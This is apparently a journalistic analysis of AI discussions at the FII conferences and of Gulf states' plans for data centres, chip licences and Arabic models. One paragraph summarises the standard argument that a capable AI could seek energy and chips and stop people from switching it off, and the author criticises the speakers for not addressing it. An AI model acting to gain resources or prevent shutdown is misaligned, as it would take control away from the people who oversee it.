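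Diamandis replied that AI would make excellent doctors free for anyone with a smartphone, as Google had done with information. Li agreed about access, but said that higher productivity "does not necessarily translate to shared prosperity", which depends on policy. Her distinction is a good answer to Diamandis, since a person can have a free AI doctor and still have no wage to pay the rent. According to the FII Institute's report on FII9, Robert Playter, the head of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said in another session that the value of robots would reach people everywhere because nobody would need an advanced degree to use one. He missed Li's distinction, since people can be able to use a robot without owning the factory it works in.

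### Weapons and cheap models

Two speakers at FII8 described how AI could do great harm. Antonio Gracias, who runs the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, compared AI to nuclear weapons. He said each country and culture will have its own models, and if a country teaches its models to hurt humans, "that will lead to a Terminator future". He wanted a global regime under which models learn to cooperate instead of competing.

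Compliance would be harder to check than under a nuclear treaty. Inspectors can count warheads and measure uranium, but a model is a file that its owner can copy in secret, and inspecting the building where it is stored would not reveal what it has learned. Gracias did not say how his regime would check compliance.

Schmidt raised a related danger at FII8, on a panel that Diamandis moderated. He expected that AI systems would begin to improve their own code within about five years, and that by 2030 to 2032 a single system would have 80 or 90 percent of the ability of the best expert in every field. "We're just not ready for it," he said, according to CEOInterviews.AI's transcript *Board of Changemakers* (2024).

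When Diamandis asked for the most dangerous outcome, Schmidt chose proliferation. He said that cheap tools will at some point be able to do significant damage, most obviously in biology. The industry's rule of thumb was that models costing less than $100 million to train were probably not that dangerous. "I have no idea why we believe that," he added. His doubt was justified, because the cost of training a model with a given ability falls over time, so a fixed cost limit lets through more capable models every year. Diamandis said that AI would also help people live longer, then turned to Porat. According to the summary by Moonshots (2024), she called safety and the benefits of AI "two sides of same coin".

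### What nobody explained about superintelligence

The FII9 session with Li and Schmidt was supposed to be about the arrival of superintelligence, but they defined it somewhat differently. Schmidt defined it as intelligence equal to or greater than that of all people combined. Li used the looser everyday meaning, AI that is better than any human, and pointed out that this already exists in translation and general knowledge. Schmidt said many people in San Francisco expected superintelligence in three to four years, but he thought it would take longer.

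Li and Schmidt both saw creativity as the main thing AI lacked. Li said an AI given all our data on the movements of the stars could not work out Newton's laws. Schmidt said today's computers could not invent relativity from everything known in 1902. He explained that current systems train towards fixed objectives, while creative people change theirs as they go, so AI probably needed another algorithmic breakthrough.

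Diamandis predicted that within five years AI would be able to "solve everything" in mathematics and science. Li disagreed, and they agreed to settle the bet at FII14. A little over a year later, AI's results in mathematics are much better than her remarks suggested. Schmidt had explained that mathematics would come early because a computer can check a proof, so a system can keep practising without waiting for physical experiments. But people posed the conjectures that AI has settled, and Li argued that asking new questions is the harder part of science. Since there will always be new questions, she is very likely to win a bet about solving everything.

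The institute's report on FII9 titled the session "Can superintelligence save or harm humanity?" The only harm the speakers discussed at any length was unequal distribution. Li mentioned human extinction in passing to rule it out, saying "unless we are going to wipe out this species, which we're not". Schmidt came closer to the subject when he said it would be "a great moment to see" if supercomputers decided that people were building power stations too slowly and designed a new source of energy for themselves.

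The standard argument that AI could escape human control begins in much the same way. More energy and chips make almost any goal easier to reach, so a capable system has a reason to acquire them, and also to stop people from switching it off. Nobody on stage discussed that second step or explained why it would not happen. Gracias and Schmidt had described people misusing AI, but in the published record of these sessions, no speaker explains how an AI that nobody intended as a weapon could end humanity, which is the fear behind Hinton's and Hubinger's estimates.

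In another FII9 session, "Governing at the speed of AI", Diamandis appeared with Emad Mostaque, the founder of the AI company Intelligent Internet. Mostaque announced the Sovereign AI Governance Engine (SAGE), a set of AI agents meant to help governments forecast the effects of their policies. Diamandis presented it as "Saudi Arabia's gift to the world", and Mostaque said it had to be open-source.

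SAGE is a tool for governing with AI. Better forecasts could help a government write rules for AI companies, but the institute's account of the session includes no proposals for such rules or for who should enforce them. Diamandis promised that SAGE would be "fully up and operational" by FII10, which is now due in October 2027.

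## Gulf plans to become an AI power

The Gulf governments that court AI companies at FII also want to become AI powers. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar broadly share a plan to own data centres, sell computing capacity abroad, build AI models that work well in Arabic, and hold stakes in foreign AI companies. In Saudi Arabia, Humain, which PIF set up in May 2025, is responsible for most of this. Aramco has since bought 49 percent of Humain and PIF keeps the rest, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

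At FII8, before Humain existed, Musk advised every country to build its own AI cluster, a large group of linked chips that work as one computer. Humain goes further than meeting its own country's needs and is building for export. According to the FII Institute, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said at FII9 that its data centres already served 150 countries and that only 5 percent of the traffic came from Saudi Arabia. These are the company's own figures, and the number of countries does not show how many users each one has.

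### The case made on stage

Amin was speaking on 28 October 2025 in a session that the FII Institute's draft programme called "Who is leading the world in AI?" The draft listed him with Ruth Porat, president of Alphabet and Google. Mike Sicilia of Oracle and Vimal Kapur of the industrial group Honeywell joined them. Amin said Saudi Arabia could become the third-largest provider of AI infrastructure, after the United States and China. Sicilia agreed that the kingdom was well placed, though Oracle makes money from such projects and is a partner in the UAE's largest one. Kapur thought the winners would be those who get the most people to use AI, which is a reason to doubt that data centres alone would make a country a leader.

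The next day Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, called the kingdom "an exciting environment for data centers", according to the FII Institute's *FII9 Day 2* (2025). She praised how fast it could build, regulate and power them. She also said OpenAI was badly short of compute, so she was speaking as a possible customer.

The usual case for the Gulf is that it has cheap energy, empty land, state money and a position between Europe, Asia and Africa. Speakers mention energy most, but electricity is a small part of what a data centre costs. In November 2026 Humain signed a loan of up to $293 million for chips that draw about 25 megawatts, or about $12 million a megawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) put the construction contract for a 100-megawatt site at about $1 billion,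 which adds $10 million a megawatt. At 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, running one megawatt for five years costs about $2.2 million, so even free electricity would save only about a tenth of the combined cost of chips, construction and power.

Getting power quickly is worth much more than getting it cheaply, because chips lose value while they wait for a grid connection. Stephen Schwarzman of Blackstone said at FII9 that power was "what's going to be in short supply". A government that controls the land, the permits and the electricity company can speed things up, so Friar's argument is stronger than the one about price.

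Location is a weaker advantage. A signal takes about 25 milliseconds to travel the 5,000 kilometres from Riyadh to London by optical fibre, a small delay compared with the seconds a chatbot takes to answer. A Saudi data centre can therefore serve three continents, but so can one in Spain. The cables are also vulnerable. Cuts in the Red Sea near Jeddah slowed internet traffic across the region in September 2025.

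### Arabic models and foreign stakes

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency, started ALLaM, the kingdom's main Arabic model, and Humain now develops it. Language models read text in fragments called tokens, and a model built mainly for English splits Arabic words into many small tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive to run on Arabic text. The developers built some versions of ALLaM by adding Arabic tokens to the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 and continuing to train it on Arabic and English text. Humain released a chatbot based on ALLaM in August 2025. The UAE has the Falcon and Jais models, and Qatar has Fanar.

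Trevor Thompson of the data company Scale AI gave the argument for such models at FII9, saying that even incredible models "meet their limits" where they have less regional or linguistic data. That is a good reason to collect Arabic data and test models on local dialects, but a weaker one to build a separate model, because foreign companies can also train on Arabic and their general models have improved very quickly.

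The Gulf states also invest in the leading AI companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. Humain plans a venture fund of $10 billion or more. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Amin said the fund would back only companies that promise to use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom. That would bring in customers, but Humain would in effect be paying for some of its own sales.

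### Pledges, contracts, licences and working data centres

Headlines about these plans tend to conflate pledges, signed agreements, export licences and working data centres. A pledge is an unenforceable statement of intent. A signed agreement binds the parties, usually with conditions. An export licence is the US government's permission to sell advanced chips to a named foreign buyer, and it doesn't oblige anyone to buy them. A working data centre has chips, power and customers, and is the only one of the four that adds compute.

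The FII Institute puts the "value of announcements" at FII9 at $50 billion, and in his foreword to its report, Al-Rumayyan mentions $250 billion "in deals made during FII's history". Announcements can include pledges, and Al-Rumayyan does not say what counts as a deal. Both totals cover tourism, property and everything else on the programme, so neither shows how much Saudi Arabia has invested in AI.

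Some pledges made in Riyadh are carried out. At FII9, Aramco and PIF signed non-binding terms for Aramco to buy a stake in Humain, and Aramco completed the purchase within about a year. Others stall. The press first reported plans for a Saudi AI fund in March 2024, and a Saudi official at FII9 was still citing a "proposed $40 billion AI fund" as evidence of the kingdom's progress. At FII8, PIF and Google Cloud announced an agreement to build an AI hub near Dammam, and at FII9 Humain and the chipmaker Qualcomm announced an agreement to build 200 megawatts of AI systems.

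Humain's recent loans went through several of these stages. In January 2026 the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender, agreed a non-binding framework of up to $1.2 billion for 250 megawatts of data centres. In November it signed loans of up to $667 million. The larger loan, of up to $373 million, pays for substations and power lines that could eventually supply 1,000 megawatts. The smaller pays for chips for only 25 megawatts. A headline could truthfully cite any of these three capacities.

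Project dates also slip. In February 2025 the developer DataVolt agreed to build data centres at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea, with a first phase of 1.5 gigawatts running by 2028. DataVolt and Humain have now started construction, but MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported that they expect the first 100 megawatts in 2028. The planned capacity of the whole campus is now 1.5 gigawatts.

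### What Humain's licensed chips would draw

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised Humain to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. That many chips would draw about 82 megawatts, based on the power use of an expansion with Nvidia that Humain announced in October 2026. The first phase of the expansion has about 6,000 B300 chips, which are closely related to the GB300, and draws 14 megawatts, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). This is about 2.3 kilowatts a chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment.

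Hancock reported that Humain's target for 2030 was 1.9 gigawatts, and Arab News later reported 3 gigawatts. The chips licensed in 2025 would fill about 4 percent of the smaller target and under 3 percent of the larger. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest AI data centre in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment. The licensed chips would fill less than a tenth of that site. Saudi data centres of every kind had a total capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026, according to official figures, nearly seven times as much as in 2021 but about half that of Colossus 2.

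Humain will probably need more licences soon. The second phase of the Nvidia expansion has about 21,000 Vera Rubin chips, which are newer and more powerful than GB300s. If the Commerce Department counts each as only two GB300s, the whole expansion would count as 48,000, exceeding the 35,000 allowed unless the customer has its own licence.

Even with a licence, Nvidia still has to deliver the chips, and many of its customers are waiting for the same ones. The data centre needs a grid connection and cooling that works through Riyadh's summers, when the temperature can pass 45 degrees. It also needs customers to rent the machines, and engineers, who Thompson said only come for "a mission to believe in" and hard technical problems. Of the 84 megawatts in the expansion, 50 are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI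 computing plan* (2026). The target for that part is June 2027, but it still depends on a final agreement.

In August 2026 AMD announced that systems using its MI355X chips were serving Humain's customers in Saudi Arabia (TradeArabia, *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). The first Nvidia chips of the new expansion were due in the last quarter of the year. The 100-megawatt site in Riyadh was still out to tender in October. Amin's third place is possible, but Saudi Arabia does not yet lead even in the Gulf.

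### The Emirates and Qatar

The UAE started earlier and has better access to chips. Its main AI company, G42, is part of the business empire of Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother. In May 2025 the Emirati and American presidents unveiled a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such project outside the United States. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

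The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were due in 2026. In late October they were still only "expected", according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Once open, this first part of the campus would draw more than twice as much power as all the chips in Humain's 2025 licence. Zanon (2026) pointed out in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that electricity could become a limit later, since the full campus might use as much as a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

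In July 2026 Washington let the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, buy advanced chips without individual licences (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Saudi Arabia does not have this status. G42's exemption lasts only until 2027 unless the company changes its structure, and its executives have held early talks about selling a majority stake to American firms. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the advisory firm McLarty Associates, told Hancock that Humain is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement. If he is right, becoming an AI power may require giving up some of the ownership that the plan was meant to secure.

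Qatar's programme is newer and smaller. The country's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Qai, which in December 2025 announced a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield. Qai is meant to build national AI infrastructure. Microsoft and Google have run cloud data centres in Qatar for several years, but as ordinary commercial services.

### Data centres as targets

Investors regarded the Gulf as a safe place in a dangerous region until February 2026, when the United States and Israel began striking Iran, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In April Iran's armed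 forces published a video with a map of the Stargate UAE site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops.

The UAE is now likely to spread most of the campus across the country, people familiar with the plans told Reuters. The first phase will probably stay where it is, with extra protection. Officials are also considering air defences, underground halls and sites inside mountains. G42 said work was going ahead as planned.

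This weakens the economic case for the Gulf. Chips training a large model must exchange data constantly, so engineers put them close together. Dispersed sites are therefore better suited to answering users' questions than to training. Bunkers and backup systems also cost money. Standard property insurance excludes acts of war, so an owner must buy separate cover or bear the loss. At Humain's price of about $12 million a megawatt, losing the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would cost more than $2 billion in chips alone.

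Reuters reported damaged data centres in other countries but not in Saudi Arabia, and Humain said in September that the war had not delayed its plans. The Houthi attacks that led to FII10's postponement came in October. In Qatar, the war interrupted production of the natural gas that fuels the country's power stations.

Investment has continued. OpenAI signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi in the autumn, and regional funds were reportedly discussing taking part in its next financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). If the fighting continues, the Gulf states may find it easier to own shares in American AI companies than to host data centres, which are exposed to drone attacks.

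### Could the chips end up in China?

American critics worry that advanced chips sold to the Gulf will reach China. Chips seem to have reached China through other countries. In November 2026 the manufacturer Gigabyte said that a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Shanghai was a sample it had shipped to Malaysia under licence, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). How the rack got to China is unconfirmed.

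Gulf governments can reply that they have accepted conditions. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reported that Nvidia is also introducing software that can locate chips to within about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to distinguish Riyadh from Shanghai, but it does not prevent a Chinese company from renting chips in the Gulf over the internet, so the operator also has to check who its customers are.

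The objection is harder to sustain now that Washington has approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). That is about 25 times the number in Humain's licence, although a fair comparison would have to account for the chips' computing power. Separately, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, criticise the relaxed controls on the UAE because it is unclear what the United States got in return.

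### Compute without elections

Voters cannot replace the government in any of the three countries. AI makes surveillance cheaper, because software can read millions of messages, a task that would once have required thousands of officers. Saudi Arabia has already sought data held by a foreign company. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent after he passed on information about the government's critics.

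Saudi Arabia proposes to offer foreign customers "data embassies", which are data centres on Saudi soil that operate under another country's law. The government published a draft law for these in 2025, and a speaker at FII9 welcomed the idea. In theory, they could protect a foreign ministry's files, but they would not protect people who live in the kingdom.

Supporters of the chip sales argue that the Gulf states would otherwise buy from China, with fewer conditions. They can add that dependence on American chips gives Washington a way to punish abuse. This is reasonable, but it works only if Washington is willing to withhold chips from an ally over human rights. The Commerce Department's stated reasons for easing controls on the UAE were trade, investment and help against Iran.

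### Can PIF afford it?

Chips and buildings cost about $22 million a megawatt in Humain's own contracts. At that rate, 1.9 gigawatts would cost roughly $41 billion and 3 gigawatts roughly $65 billion. The Aramco transaction brought SR9.9 billion ($2.6 billion) in contributions for future investment. PIF has about $900 billion in assets, but much of that is tied up in companies and unfinished developments, and it has told the companies it owns to ask it for less money. At FII9, Al-Rumayyan listed six priorities for 2026 to 2030, ranging from tourism to clean energy, but did not name AI as one of them.

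Humain therefore plans to raise $2.5 billion from outside investors for data centres. Long contracts with good customers would let it borrow much of the remaining money it needs, as data-centre companies do elsewhere. Amin told FII9 that he wanted to list the company in Riyadh and New York by 2029, but Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal warned that a listing then would come in the middle of construction, with most of the spending still ahead. Aramco's purchase helps fund Humain, but it only moved part of the risk from one state-owned body to another.

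### Saudi rules on safety and oversight

The kingdom's main document on AI safety is a set of ethics principles that SDAIA issued in 2023, covering areas including fairness, privacy, reliability and safety, transparency and accountability. The principles sort AI systems by risk and rule out those with unacceptable risk. Under them, developers should ensure that people can oversee their systems. The principles are guidance, unlike the kingdom's data protection law, which is binding and which it began to enforce in 2024.

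SDAIA wrote the principles mainly for particular uses of AI, such as helping to decide who gets a loan or a medical treatment. Human oversight of these uses can be as simple as an official who reviews each decision and can reverse it. The dangers that Musk and Son described in Riyadh would come from systems far more capable than the people reviewing them. A company that rents out chips, unlike a developer, also may not know what is being trained on them. If Humain reaches even its lower target, Saudi Arabia will need rules on who may rent that much compute and for what.
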